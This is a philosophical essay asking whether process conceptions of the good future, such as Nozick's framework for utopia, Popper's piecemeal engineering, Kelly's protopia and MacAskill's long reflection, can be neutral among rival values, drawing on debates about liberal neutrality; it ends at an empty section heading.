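# Can a Process Conception of the Good Future Be Value-Neutral?

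## What is a process conception of the good future?

A process conception of the good future describes how a society should develop or make decisions over the long run, but leaves the final result open. A utopia in the ordinary sense, by contrast, describes the finished society and how people live in it. Philosophers and futurists have proposed several process conceptions since the 1940s. Many of these thinkers hope that people with very different moral and religious views could accept the same process, even though they would never accept the same utopia.

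The older kind of plan is a blueprint, which describes an end state. An example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. According to a summary quoted in Cold Takes' *Why describing utopia goes badly*, members of the novel's community work about four hours a day, may choose a new workplace each morning, and use no money except a points system that gives extra leisure to those who take on unpleasant jobs. An inspector could visit a town and check whether it matches this description. Suppose instead that the founders of a new country adopt only two rules: any group may set up a town on whatever terms its members accept, and any member may leave. These rules define a process. They don't determine how long people will work, and one of the towns might turn out to be a copy of Walden Two.

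In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished utopians from people who favour a process by what each has to settle before acting. The utopian thinks political action is rational only once we have fixed our ultimate ends, so he needs a fairly detailed blueprint of the ideal state and another of the historical path to it. Someone who favours a process thinks he can act sensibly without either blueprint. He still has aims, often strong ones, but no picture of the final state that all the steps lead to.

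### Three families of process

The first family consists of frameworks of voluntary communities, also called archipelagos, in which people form, join and leave communities with different rules under a common authority with few powers. The best-known defender is the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His common authority is the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Members have an exit right, an enforceable freedom to leave. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that this state is the setting in which people try out particular utopias, as many as their differing values require, and is not itself a utopia. Since the inhabitants judge each community by their own standards, the account is supposed to need no conception of the good, a view of what makes a life or a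 society worthwhile.

A second group of writers would improve society step by step. Popper called his version piecemeal engineering. In the Brussels address, he advises choosing the most urgent evil, patiently persuading people that they can get rid of it, and attacking it directly, for example by building hospitals to fight epidemics or guaranteeing a minimum income to fight poverty. He leaves happiness to private effort. The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word protopia in 2011 for a society that gets a little better each year and doesn't aim at a perfect state. He suggests an improvement of one or two percent a year, which would compound over a century to a factor of about 2.7 or 7.2 respectively. His original blog post, The Technium's *Protopia*, gave a protopia as many new problems as new benefits, so it is hard to see where the improvement would lie. In his later account, the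 improvement is a gain in options. Ships bring shipwrecks and cheap food brings obesity, but each round of problem and solution leaves people with slightly more occupations, places to live, and ways of expressing themselves to choose from. Kelly therefore measures improvement by the options people gain, whereas Popper measures it by the miseries removed.

Other philosophers put reflection first. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), an online forum post, collects the early descriptions. In one interview, MacAskill imagines a world that has cut the risk of extinction to nearly zero and in which perhaps ten billion people spend ten thousand years debating what is of value, while holding off from settling other stars.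 In another, he suggests a million years. He has since treated the long reflection as one case of a more general idea, viatopia. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay he published with the research organisation Forethought, defines this as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", whatever such a future turns out to be. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) had already sketched such a state, with very little risk of extinction or comparable catastrophe, room for many moral outlooks, many futures still open, and thoughtful procedures for major decisions. In that series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They add "if applicable", since not every moral view puts numbers on futures.

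These families compete. MacAskill thinks protopia cannot guide anyone through the arrival of superintelligence, artificial intelligence far beyond the best humans in every domain, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to rank them. "Fix the most urgent problem" doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. The families also overlap. MacAskill allows that a long reflection might end without agreement, with part of civilisation pursuing art and flourishing and another part pursuing bliss, which looks a good deal like Nozick's archipelago on a larger scale.

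### Why people want a process

MacAskill observes in his essay for Forethought that fiction and philosophy since Plato's *Republic* have described scores of ideal societies that look dystopian to us, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. Attempts to build a utopia have turned out even worse. The Open Utopia's *Introduction* lists Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Maoist China as examples, but argues that we need utopia anyway.

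Popper's argument is about what any utopian blueprint demands of the people who carry it out, so unlike a list of regimes, it doesn't raise the question of which regimes were really utopian. No science can decide between two ultimate ends, so utopians who disagree are like followers of rival religions. Reaching the ideal state takes a long time, and the aim has to stay the same throughout. But people's ideas change in the meantime, especially in a period of upheaval. Even benevolent planners then face a dilemma. If they change the aim too, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one. If they refuse, they must silence those who have changed their minds.

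However, past moral errors support humility about processes as well as end states. MacAskill's favourite example is Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who defended slavery by arguing that some people could not have good things in life without it. Aristotle was mistaken about whose life counts. Anyone who designs a process must also decide at the outset whose life counts, and could be just as wrong.

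People also disagree about what a good future would be. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a summary of Nozick's chapter, quotes his remark that the world he would most like to live in "will not be precisely the one you would choose". Kelly writes that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". Popper is more hopeful. He claims that people agree much more readily about evils than about ideals, because those who suffer from poverty or war can describe it to the rest of us, whereas ideal goods exist only in the dreams of poets and prophets. He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible for poverty and war. MacAskill has a similar hope for the long reflection. If people with all sorts of values can see it as good by their own standards, they can start cooperating now and postpone the argument about which future to aim for.

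The newest motive for a process conception is the risk of lock-in, where later generations cannot undo some choice, institution or set of values. Extinction is the extreme case. Another would be a regime with the technology to permanently prevent its own overthrow. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which MichaelA quotes, gives the attempt to spread to the stars as a possible example of an irreversible decision. People usually expect their grandchildren to correct their mistakes, but if a wrong blueprint were locked in, their grandchildren couldn't correct it, and it could spoil everything that came after. This is why MacAskill wants "as little locked in as possible" while the reflection lasts.

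Lock-in is a bigger problem for step-by-step improvement than for reflection, because trial and repair assumes that later steps can fix earlier ones. Kelly partly concedes this. He says protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding of improvements, and he wants asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring to prevent interruptions. So even protopia needs some people to look far ahead.

### The objection

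Critics reply that nobody can write down a process without taking sides. A usable process needs rules about who may decide, what they may choose, and what counts as an improvement, and each of these rules conflicts with some people's deepest convictions.

Nozick's framework lets individuals decide what kind of society they want by choosing where to live. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* quotes his condition that "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others", which excludes any creed that requires its followers to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* says that in his last book Nozick held that a society may use coercion to enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. That is a moral position that many people reject. Jonathan Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism,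 And Utopia*, points out that for the old, the sick and the poor, the minimal state is closer to a nightmare than a dream.

Popper is more open than most about his own values. He wants everyone to have the right to arrange his own life, so far as others can have the same right, and he admits that his rationalism rests on "an irrational faith in the attitude of reasonableness". He expects his case against utopia to persuade only people who already hate violence. Kelly counts having more options as progress. MacAskill wants to arrange collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time, which treats argument, rather than revelation or obedience, as the way to reach moral truth.

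A defender probably can't make the process so minimal that nobody has grounds to complain. Without answers to any of the three questions, all that remains is "proceed wisely", which guides nobody, and restoring any one of the answers disadvantages somebody. The process is also only partly open to revision, though a defender might cite that openness as what distinguishes it from a blueprint. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include enough stability that no one can easily overturn its structures, so he would accept a mild lock-in of the process to prevent a worse lock-in of something else. This may well be sensible, but a person who rejects the process then has much the same complaint as a person who has to live under someone else's blueprint.

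The objection does not prove that all such commitments are equally partisan. A rule against killing one's neighbours also favours some values over others, but almost no one objects to it. How far this weakens the critics' case depends on what they and the defenders mean by "neutral".

### Three people

It helps to have particular people in mind, chosen because they want very different things.

The believer belongs to a strict religious community. She believes that God has set out how people should live, that her elders interpret his law, and that a child who leaves is lost. Nozick would let her community have its own town, which most utopians would not, but only as a voluntary association that anyone may quit. She doesn't think her community is a voluntary association. She would see some of what Kelly counts as new options as new temptations. Popper thinks people can easily agree about evils,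 but the evil she minds most is apostasy, which he doesn't list.

The suffering-reducer thinks that preventing suffering comes before creating anything good. This view is "downside-focused," Lukas Gloor's term, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, for value systems that in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. Popper's view is close to the suffering-reducer's. He thinks public policy should urgently address misery but not try to promote happiness, and he forbids weighing one person's misery against another's happiness. Voluntary communities worry the suffering-reducer far more than Popper's view does, because some of those who suffer inside a community, most obviously animals, cannot leave it.

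The maximiser wants the largest possible population of flourishing beings, across as much of the universe as they can reach. Her view is "upside-focused" in Gloor's terms, because it gives great importance to how good a very good future could be. When Popper tells governments not to aim at happiness, he rejects her whole programme. Under the long reflection, she would have to wait. MacAskill answers that even a million years is very little compared with the time ahead, and she can accept that if she trusts the reflection to end and to leave her kind of future available. She objects more to protopia, which Kelly calls "the good-enough future". MacAskill suggests that the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its glaring flaws, might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures we could feasibly reach. If he is right, settling for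 a good-enough future would, by her standards, lose nearly all the value we could have achieved.

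## What would it mean for such a plan to be neutral?

The believer, the suffering-reducer and the maximiser could each call a process biased and mean something different by it. The believer might object to the reasons people gave for adopting the process, to what its rules allow her community to do, or to how few followers her faith has left after a century under the process. Political philosophers have argued over this ambiguity since the 1970s, mostly in debates about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good.

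### Three senses of neutrality

In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) distinguishes between a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's foreseeable effects. People who ask for neutrality may want it in any of these.

A rule has neutrality of justification if the case for it does not rest on the superiority of any conception of the good. Charles Larmore, one of the main defenders of this kind of neutrality, holds that the state should not promote a way of life "because of its presumed intrinsic superiority" (quoted in Lehning, *Liberalism and Capabilities*, 1990). Officials may know that a rule will hurt some group, provided their reason for adopting it is not that some way of life is superior.

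A rule has neutrality of effect if it makes no conception of the good easier or harder to live by than another. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, used a demanding version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz's neutral party helps or hinders the rivals "to an equal degree", and its reason for acting is that the effect on their fortunes is equal. A state that affected them equally by accident would be neutral only as a by-product.

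Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment. A rule is neutral in this sense if it helps or hinders rival conceptions of the good equally, even if they then fare unequally. Raz's wording is similar, but he measures help by what it does for the parties, whereas Patten measures it by what the state puts in. In one of Patten's examples, a local authority treats all groups equally by opening a field to any that wants to play a team sport. The effects are very unequal, because softball is popular enough for its players to get their games, while the few cricketers never find enough people for a match.

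Suppose a country requires every child to attend a common school. Whether this is neutral depends on which sense of neutrality one has in mind, and on what the school teaches and why.

| The rule and the reason for it | Justification | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arithmetic, science and civics, because every adult will need them | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| The same lessons, because a life of independent thought is better than a life of obedience | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
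| The same lessons plus the majority's hymns, because singing together makes pupils trust each other | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |

In the first version, officials assume nothing about how the pupils ought to live. Patten defends common schools in much the same way, arguing that they can teach what citizens need under many different conceptions of the good. The believer still loses, because some of her community's children will learn about other ways of life and want them. If the officials instead use the argument about independent thought, she loses just as much, but their rule fails the test of justification.

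The hymns resemble Patten's case of an established church. Legislators who have no idea whether a religion is true might establish it to raise the state's authority with the majority. Their reason is neutral, but most people would say the state is plainly taking sides. This is Patten's main ground for thinking that neutral reasons aren't enough.

The weakest entries in the table are the two "neutral" verdicts on treatment. Patten needs to measure what the state puts in without measuring the results. This can be done for money or access to a field, but it is harder for a curriculum. He admits that schools are a less pure example than the fire service, which protects a synagogue in the same way as any other building. The believer can say that her community wants reading and arithmetic but has no use for biology, and that the state has therefore given her only half as much education as her neighbours.

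### Why equal effects are out of reach

Few liberals ask for neutrality of effect. Patten, following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), points out that even the least controversial liberal rules help some ways of life more than others. Boring and unpopular ways of life shrink when people are free to leave them, though they might have survived if the law had locked people in. People with expensive tastes find it harder to live as they want when everyone gets a fair share of resources, and liberals don't usually think anybody owes them compensation.

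Raz doubts that we know what equal effects would be. He considers Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay trades with neither, but it could supply a commodity that only one of them lacks. If withholding the commodity counts as hindering, Uruguay has to start supplying one side in order to stay neutral, which is the opposite of what people normally mean by the word. Whether it counts as hindering depends on the baseline for comparison, and Raz thinks there are always several baselines, with no rational ground for preferring one. The school has the same problem. Compulsory lessons until sixteen hinder the believer's community a good deal if the baseline is no schooling at all, but they are a concession to it if the baseline is compulsory lessons until twenty.

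Iwasa adds that neutrality is harder to achieve with more people. Suppose people want different amounts of a single good. If one wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa suggests that the state could approximate neutrality by providing 1,000. This brings the ratios between the three distances close to one, but the largest difference between the distances is 10, compared with 5 when the state provides 1. It would also give everyone far more than they want in order to treat them equally.

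Some options also exclude each other physically. Avigail Ferdman, as summarised by the editors of *Public Reason* (2017), argues that a state may be able to accommodate several languages, but when two uses of the same space are incompatible, it has to endorse somebody's idea of how to live there. The same applies to regions of the universe. If the maximiser wants to settle a galaxy and others want to leave it alone, no rule can satisfy both.

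In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin calls a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent", not just unattainable. Some great goods cannot be combined, and every choice between them "may entail an irreparable loss". The philosopher John Rawls took over this idea in *Political Liberalism* (2005), which asks how people with reasonable but incompatible doctrines can live in concord. He accepts that no social world is without loss, and that even just institutions will leave some worthwhile ways of life too little room to survive.

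Raz goes further and denies that anyone can approximate neutrality. This seems too strong. People choosing between two curricula don't need a baseline to see that one burdens the believer much less than the other and burdens nobody else more. They can prefer the less burdensome one without knowing what perfectly equal effects would look like.

### Nozick on the nonneutral state

Nozick answered the complaint about unequal effects in a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* headed "The Nonneutral State". People in the minimal state end up with very different holdings, and under other rules some of them might have changed places. A critic could conclude that the minimal state favors those who do better under it.

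Nozick replies with a deliberately extreme case in which some men are potential rapists of women and no women are potential rapists of anyone. A law against rape then benefits the sexes unequally, but it would be absurd for the potential rapists to call it sexist, because people's right to control their own bodies and choose their sexual partners independently justifies the law. He concludes that unequal effects do not make a rule nonneutral if it has this kind of justification and people adopted it or keep it for roughly that reason, not for the sake of the unequal benefits. (He raises, but doesn't answer, the question of what to say when a justified rule survives only because some people benefit from it.) So a critic of the minimal state has to discuss whether its rules are justified, not just who benefits from them.

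Nozick is right that unequal effects prove nothing by themselves. However, a theocrat could use the same argument. Her law against apostasy hurts apostates, but it has an independent justification, since God forbids apostasy, and her people enforce it for that reason. Nozick would presumably answer that this justification appeals to one religion. The dispute is then about whether the justification is neutral, and he has to show that his own doesn't depend in the same way on a view that others reject. This is easy for the law against rape, because people with almost any outlook can condemn rape. It is much harder for strong property rights. Many people think that the hungry have a claim on the surplus of the rich, and a state that protects the whole surplus rejects that view.

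Nozick also thinks that anyone who calls a rule nonneutral "presupposes that it is unfair". Raz gives a reason to distinguish neutrality from fairness, using an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children appeal to their father in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. The father has been neutral, but the younger child still has a grievance. If he sides with the younger child, he is no longer neutral, but he may well be fair. A defender of some process could likewise concede that it is not neutral and argue that its bias is fair.

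### Why be neutral at all?

Even a defender with neutral reasons for every rule must explain why neutral reasons matter. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, thinks nobody can explain this without taking sides: "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification." Theocrats and Stalinists have their own ideas about what justifies a law. Someone who tells them that only neutral reasons count prefers her idea of politics to theirs, and if she gives a further reason, they can ask whether that one is neutral. The same problem arises when we choose between senses of neutrality. According to *Neutrality, Political*, whether we should require neutral reasons or equal impact must depend on the deeper values we wanted neutrality to serve.

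Larmore stops the regress at equal respect. As Lehning explains the view, we owe other people equal respect because they can work out their own conception of the good life, so the state should not rank one conception above the rest. This already treats working out one's own view as especially important. The believer may agree that everyone deserves respect as a creature of God, but deny that respect means leaving a neighbour in error. Critics often make the more general charge that neutrality favours individualistic ways of life. Kymlicka distinguishes three versions of this charge and argues that each misreads liberal theory. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls 1988) also treats it as a misunderstanding. The suffering-reducer has a different complaint, which concerns animals. They are among the beings she worries about most, but they cannot work out a conception of the good,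 so this argument gives no one a reason to consider them.

An appeal to civil peace seems to commit a defender to much less. Arneson (2003) notes in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that supporters of neutrality see it as a generalisation of religious tolerance. Tolerance has an obvious practical advantage, since rival churches that fight over the state may both end up worse off than if neither had it. Nozick argues similarly that people want to capture a state that can hand out economic benefits, and that the minimal state is the least attractive one to capture.

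But this persuades only people who rank peace above victory, and a believer who thinks souls are at stake may not. It also persuades them only while they expect to lose much by fighting. According to Lehning, Rawls worries that a modus vivendi, a truce based on interest, depends on chance and the balance of forces. That is a serious weakness in a plan that has to last for centuries. Peace also does not always favour neutrality. Patten's legislators establish the majority's church because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority.

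Other defenders appeal to doubt about the good. If nobody knows which way of life is best, nobody should use the state to promote one. A more modest version, which Patten thinks is a valid concern, is that officials who set out to promote valuable lives will often promote the wrong ones. In both versions the doubt has to be selective. Someone who doubted every moral claim would have no reason to believe in neutrality either, so the defender must explain why we should be more confident about justice than about the good. Some writers slip from doubt into a different claim. Lehning says that people can live fulfilled lives in many ways, without "any perceptible hierarchy among them". This is a substantive view about the good, and both the believer and the maximiser reject it.

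Patten gives up the search for a neutral foundation. He thinks neutrality is "downstream" of other values, much as the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. He bases neutrality on the principle that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. If a town builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes and provides nothing comparable for anyone else, residents who don't care about lacrosse lose resources they needed for their own aims. Patten thinks this is unfair to them. He applies the same argument to public funding for ways of life that really are better than others, because some people will not take them up and will have to pay anyway.

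This seems the most candid answer to the regress, but it makes neutrality a weighty reason that other reasons can override. Patten also concedes that neutrality depends on a disputed view of justice, on which fairness concerns the resources people have and not how well they succeed with them. Many advocates of a process wanted something that people could accept whatever they valued, and Patten doesn't offer that.

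### Neutral among which views, and at which level?

Sher (2009) complains in *The principle of neutrality* that philosophers have discussed neutrality far more often than they have formulated it carefully. People often confuse the question of which views a plan should be neutral among with the question of whether its reasons, its rules or its outcomes should be neutral.

Most defenders of neutrality first limit the range of views it covers. According to Lehning, Rawls wants the state to ensure an equal opportunity to advance any "permissible" conception of the good, meaning any that respects his principles of justice. Patten excludes conceptions that are hostile to other people's self-determination, because a person who holds one would be demanding for himself what he denies to others. Those who seek an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for their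 own different reasons, need a test of reasonableness to decide whose outlook counts. A plan could therefore be perfectly neutral among the views it covers and still exclude the views of half the people who have to live under it.

Neutrality can also apply at different levels, either to single laws or to a whole system of laws. Lehning takes this distinction from the philosopher Peter de Marneffe. Under legislative neutrality, lawmakers need a neutral reason for each law, while under constitutional neutrality they need neutral reasons only for the system as a whole. Advocates of a process usually want something closer to constitutional neutrality. Nozick's towns, for example, may make their own rules, however partisan, as long as the framework above them is neutral.

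Suppose a defender says this framework is neutral because every community has the same rights under it, and a critic replies that the believer's community will shrink. Both may be right, because the defender is talking about rules and the critic about outcomes. If the critic replies instead that the framework has no place for a community that forbids its members to leave, she is still talking about rules, but she has widened the range of views the framework is supposed to be neutral among. The defender can't dismiss this exclusion as a side effect and has to explain why that community falls outside the range.

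For the far future, the range has to include views that nobody holds yet. Raz distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. One concerns people's chances of realising the conception of the good they already have. The other, more radical kind also covers how likely they are to adopt one conception rather than another. Wojciech Sadurski, one of Raz's critics, considers the radical kind impossible and thinks liberals need only the first. His reply is sensible for a government whose citizens already have a conception of the good, but people who will live five hundred years from now don't have one yet, and the schools, laws and technologies they inherit will affect which ones they adopt. A planner who promised them equal effects would therefore need the radical kind of neutrality, which Raz and Sadurski both think impossible. She would do better to promise neutral reasons or equal treatment.

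## Is Nozick's framework for utopia neutral among ways of life?

Critics often reject Nozick's minimal state because they reject the theory of individual rights behind it. In the chapter on utopia, Nozick tries to defend the same state without that theory, starting from what people mean by "utopia". Bader points out that if this defence succeeded, critics could no longer reject the minimal state just by denying the rights. The defence would also come close to neutrality of justification.

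### Imagined worlds

Nozick takes utopia to be the best of all possible worlds. People disagree about which world that is, so he requires a utopia to be the best world for each person who lives in it. To find out what such a world would be like, he supposes that a person can create any world, along with its inhabitants, by imagining it. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, and can either stay or leave for a world of their own, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association", and one where some departures are forbidden an "east-berlin".

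The power to leave rules out exploitation. If someone creates a world in which he is an absolute monarch, his subjects will imagine the same world without him and move there. People will likewise leave any group they would be better off without, so a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better on their own. Nozick compares this condition to the core of a game, a concept from economics. An allocation is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off using only its own resources.

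He then asks what terms an association would offer a newcomer. Its members will admit her only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get her. Suppose a town would gain 10 units from having a doctor. If it offers her 6, another town that values her equally can offer 8, and because people can imagine any number of other towns, the bidding stops only at 10. She therefore receives her marginal contribution, the amount her presence adds, as workers do in the textbook model of a competitive market. The members of an association may prefer another principle, such as equal shares, but they must all accept it, since anyone who disagrees will leave.

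This is a problem for neutrality, because in the model people can be paid by contribution without anyone's approval but can share equally only if everyone agrees. Nozick could answer that he has only described what happens when people are free to leave. A socialist would reply that the strong owe something to the weak, and that in the model the strong can escape this obligation, at no loss to themselves, by imagining a world without the weak.

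The suffering-reducer objects instead that only "rational" creatures can imagine worlds and leave them. By "rational" creatures, Nozick means beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights. A world full of miserable animals is therefore stable as long as its human inhabitants like it. Nozick admits that some of the imagined worlds will be undesirable, because all their inhabitants might accept an atrocious principle.

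Nozick also has to limit what people can imagine. Otherwise someone could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and they would never leave. He therefore forbids anyone to describe a world so that its inhabitants must, by logic or by any causal law the imaginer knows, most want to live there. Real communities are under no such restriction. They raise children and usually hope the children will want to stay.

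### Is any world stable?

Nozick doesn't prove that stable worlds exist, and he gives a case in which they wouldn't. If a community of *n* members produces *n*² units of utility and shares them equally, each member gets *n*. Everyone then does better in a larger community, so people will keep leaving for larger ones forever.

The definition of stability is also circular. People compare their world only with alternatives that they think would last, so a world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better world that is also stable. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) gives a simpler version, in which a world is stable if its members would not rather be in any other world. Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. We can test whether a world is stable by looking at the worlds its members would prefer, then checking whether each of those is unstable because of some still better stable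 world, and so on, even if we can't always list all the conditions.

A later paper on the model argues that the circular definition is fatally flawed. It proves four theorems, called indeterminacy, stable dystopia, nobody's utopia and redundancy, and concludes that we should use the non-circular definition.

Two cases illustrate the problem. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with the same two inhabitants, and each inhabitant prefers a different one. By the circular definition, each world is stable if the other is not. The definition doesn't determine which one is stable, and Bader's procedure would alternate between them forever. Now suppose a lonely man can imagine many worlds in which he has company, but everyone he imagines would leave him for some stable world of their own. None of the worlds he would prefer is stable, so the world in which he is alone and miserable counts as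 stable, and Nozick would have to call it a utopia.

The non-circular definition avoids both results, but it is hard to satisfy. A frustrated tyrant can always imagine a world of unwilling subjects and wish he lived there, even though his subjects would leave at once. No world that contains him is therefore stable, however happy everyone else is. So Nozick can choose a definition on which some utopias are miserable, or one on which a single person with impossible wishes can prevent a utopia.

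### From worlds to towns

Nozick lists several problems that arise when real communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nobody can create the neighbours they want, so a person may wish for a kind of community that too few others wish for. Communities interfere with one another and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes resources. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

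Because moving is a burden, a person may stay in a community that she doesn't think is best. Suppose a woman values life in her town at 5 and life in another town at 8, but the move itself would make her worse off by 4. She stays, because 8 − 4 is less than 5. If all her neighbours are in the same position, the town will look stable although everyone would rather live somewhere else. Coercion can have the same effect. Bader therefore treats stability as a sign of utopia only where nobody is coerced and moving is no burden. The second condition never holds in practice. To get closer to it, a state might have to help people move, and that would make it more than minimal.

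Nozick acknowledges that the real world is far from the model. If we can't meet all its conditions, he says, it isn't obvious that we should meet as many as possible, since meeting most of them might be worse than having something quite different. He claims only to make a case that the framework is better than arrangements even less like the model.

Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Nozick's chapter. One is that the minimal state should inspire us as utopias do, because it is the real-world counterpart of a process that produces them. Bader calls a framework a meta-utopia if the members of each association within it consider that association a utopia. He doubts that being a meta-utopia is enough to inspire everyone. People who value choice or diversity may well find such a framework inspiring, but their reasons depend on particular conceptions of the good. A religious believer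 might find a convent inspiring, but she would not be inspired by a region with one convent and forty casinos merely because all their members were content. The argument also fails to favour the minimal state over many states with more than minimal powers, since they too leave room for utopian experiments.

### Filters instead of blueprints

As Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs Nozick's case for many communities, he first analyses the idea of utopia, then argues that no single utopia exists, and concludes that only a meta-utopia can stably accommodate this fact. The second step is a claim about the good. To support it, Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. He finds it incredible that one society could be best for all of them. His argument works if people's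 best lives don't all fit into one kind of community, or if many very different lives tie for best.

The believer denies both. She thinks the life God commands is best for Sinatra too, whether or not he would have enjoyed it. If the case for the framework depends on this step, it rests on a view of the good that she rejects, so the framework's justification isn't neutral.

Nozick has another argument for people who think there is one best society. He asks how they would find out what it is. They could use a design device, which means thinking up a description of the best society. He asks us to imagine cavemen designing the best society for all time, and whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The alternative is a filter device, which starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. Building a filter usually takes less knowledge, since its designer needs to recognise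 only some of the faults a good society must not have.

Under the framework, people filter communities themselves by trying them out and leaving or altering the ones they don't like. Founders copy what works, so new proposals improve along with the communities that survive. People can also return to a pattern they once rejected if conditions change, whereas biological evolution cannot easily recover a lost mutation.

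This is a strong argument against a planner who thinks he has worked out the ideal society. It has less force against the believer, who thinks God has told her the answer and sees no need for an experiment to find it. Nozick himself says that a filter's output depends on what the filter selects against. His filter removes communities that people choose to leave, so it will find the best society only if people tend to recognise it when they live in it. The believer thinks that people often leave good communities because of temptation.

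The filter also supports a second argument that Bader distinguishes, that the minimal state is the best means of reaching utopia. He replies that this depends on circumstances. If people are too timid to experiment, a larger state could pay them to try. If a hundred families want to found a new town together but nobody will go first, a larger state could coordinate the move. Nozick acknowledges the point about experiments, noting that the best rate of innovation might require higher taxes on people who don't innovate, though his framework leaves people free to stagnate.

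Treating utopia as a goal to approximate can even justify force. Bader imagines an association that would collapse if one member left for one she likes better. Suppose she is the only doctor in a town of a hundred. If the others make her stay, 99 people can live in the community they think best, whereas only she can if she leaves. Nozick would not let the town force her to stay, because she has rights, but he put rights aside at the start of the chapter. Nor can he say that her preference outweighs the others', because, as Bader notes, deciding how much weight each person's preferences should have requires a moral premise.

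### The minimal state as common ground

Nozick's boldest claim to neutrality is that almost every utopian will find the framework acceptable at some time or other. Each thinks that good and rational people would freely choose the pattern of community he favours, so he will not need compulsion once everyone is good and rational. Nozick calls utopians existential if they want their pattern to be available to those who like it, and missionary if they hope to persuade everyone to adopt it. Both can support the framework now. Only imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, will oppose the framework, and they will do so only while others disagree with them.

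The phrase "at some time or other" makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. A theocrat and a revolutionary communist may agree that voluntary communities would suit a world of saints. If each believes that the neighbours are not yet saints, this agreement gives neither of them a reason to support a minimal state today. In a footnote, Nozick describes an even more stubborn opponent, who thinks that people are corrupt, that they cannot become uncorrupt, and that somebody must therefore impose the right pattern forever. Nozick says that people who would force the corrupt to be good are so obviously fallible that few of us will give them the power. This explains why the rest of us should refuse them, but it does not show that they share any common ground with us.

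Bader offers a more careful version, in which the minimal state is the most extensive state that could in principle let everyone live in the community they consider best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose a larger state bans communities without schools. The ban keeps anyone who wants to live in such a community out of utopia, and it has no effect if nobody wants to. So if everyone lived in the community they considered best, even a large state would in effect do only what the minimal state does. Bader thinks this part of Nozick's case succeeds, and that nobody should oppose the minimal state in principle.

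However, the resulting minimal state isn't quite the one Nozick defended in the rest of his book. Bader shows only that the state should do no more than a minimal state does, so an even smaller state, or none, might work just as well. The argument also doesn't determine who owns what, although protecting property is one of the minimal state's main jobs.

A more alarming gap arises because the test of utopia is whether each living person is content with their community, no matter how they became content. Bader points out that a ruler could pass this test by killing or brainwashing everyone who was discontented. Nozick's theory of rights forbids both, but the argument from utopia doesn't. The two can even conflict. If a man signs a contract to stay in a community for ten years and changes his mind after two, Nozick's theory of rights allows the community to hold him to it. But he is no longer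 in the community he thinks best, so utopia requires that he leave. If Nozick relies on his theory of rights to get acceptable answers, his case for the framework is no more neutral than that theory.

Some critics don't accept that the minimal state is common ground even in the limited sense. Fowler (1980), in *Stability and Utopia*, objects that from the communities' point of view the minimal state is "forcing its ideals on them". Bader answers that Fowler misreads the framework as outlawing communities with imperialistic beliefs, when it outlaws only the use of force on other people. But he grants the complaint about ideals. People can choose their community but not their framework, so the minimal state is imposed on anyone who would have preferred another. Bader adds that any other framework would also be imposed on somebody, and that having none would please only anarchists.

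According to Bader, the minimal state is still special in that it can accommodate all "self-regarding first-order preferences", which are preferences about the community one belongs to. He leaves out preferences about how people in other communities live, and about the framework that governs them all, because these cannot all be satisfied together. If one person wants the whole world to be Catholic and another wants it to be Muslim, one of them will be disappointed under any arrangement, but a utopia has to be best for each of us.

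This leaves out most of what the maximiser and the suffering-reducer care about, since both are concerned with lives far beyond their own community. Each could live in an ideal town and still think the world was going terribly wrong, yet on Bader's test the framework would have given them everything that counts.

### A town that one of them wants to leave

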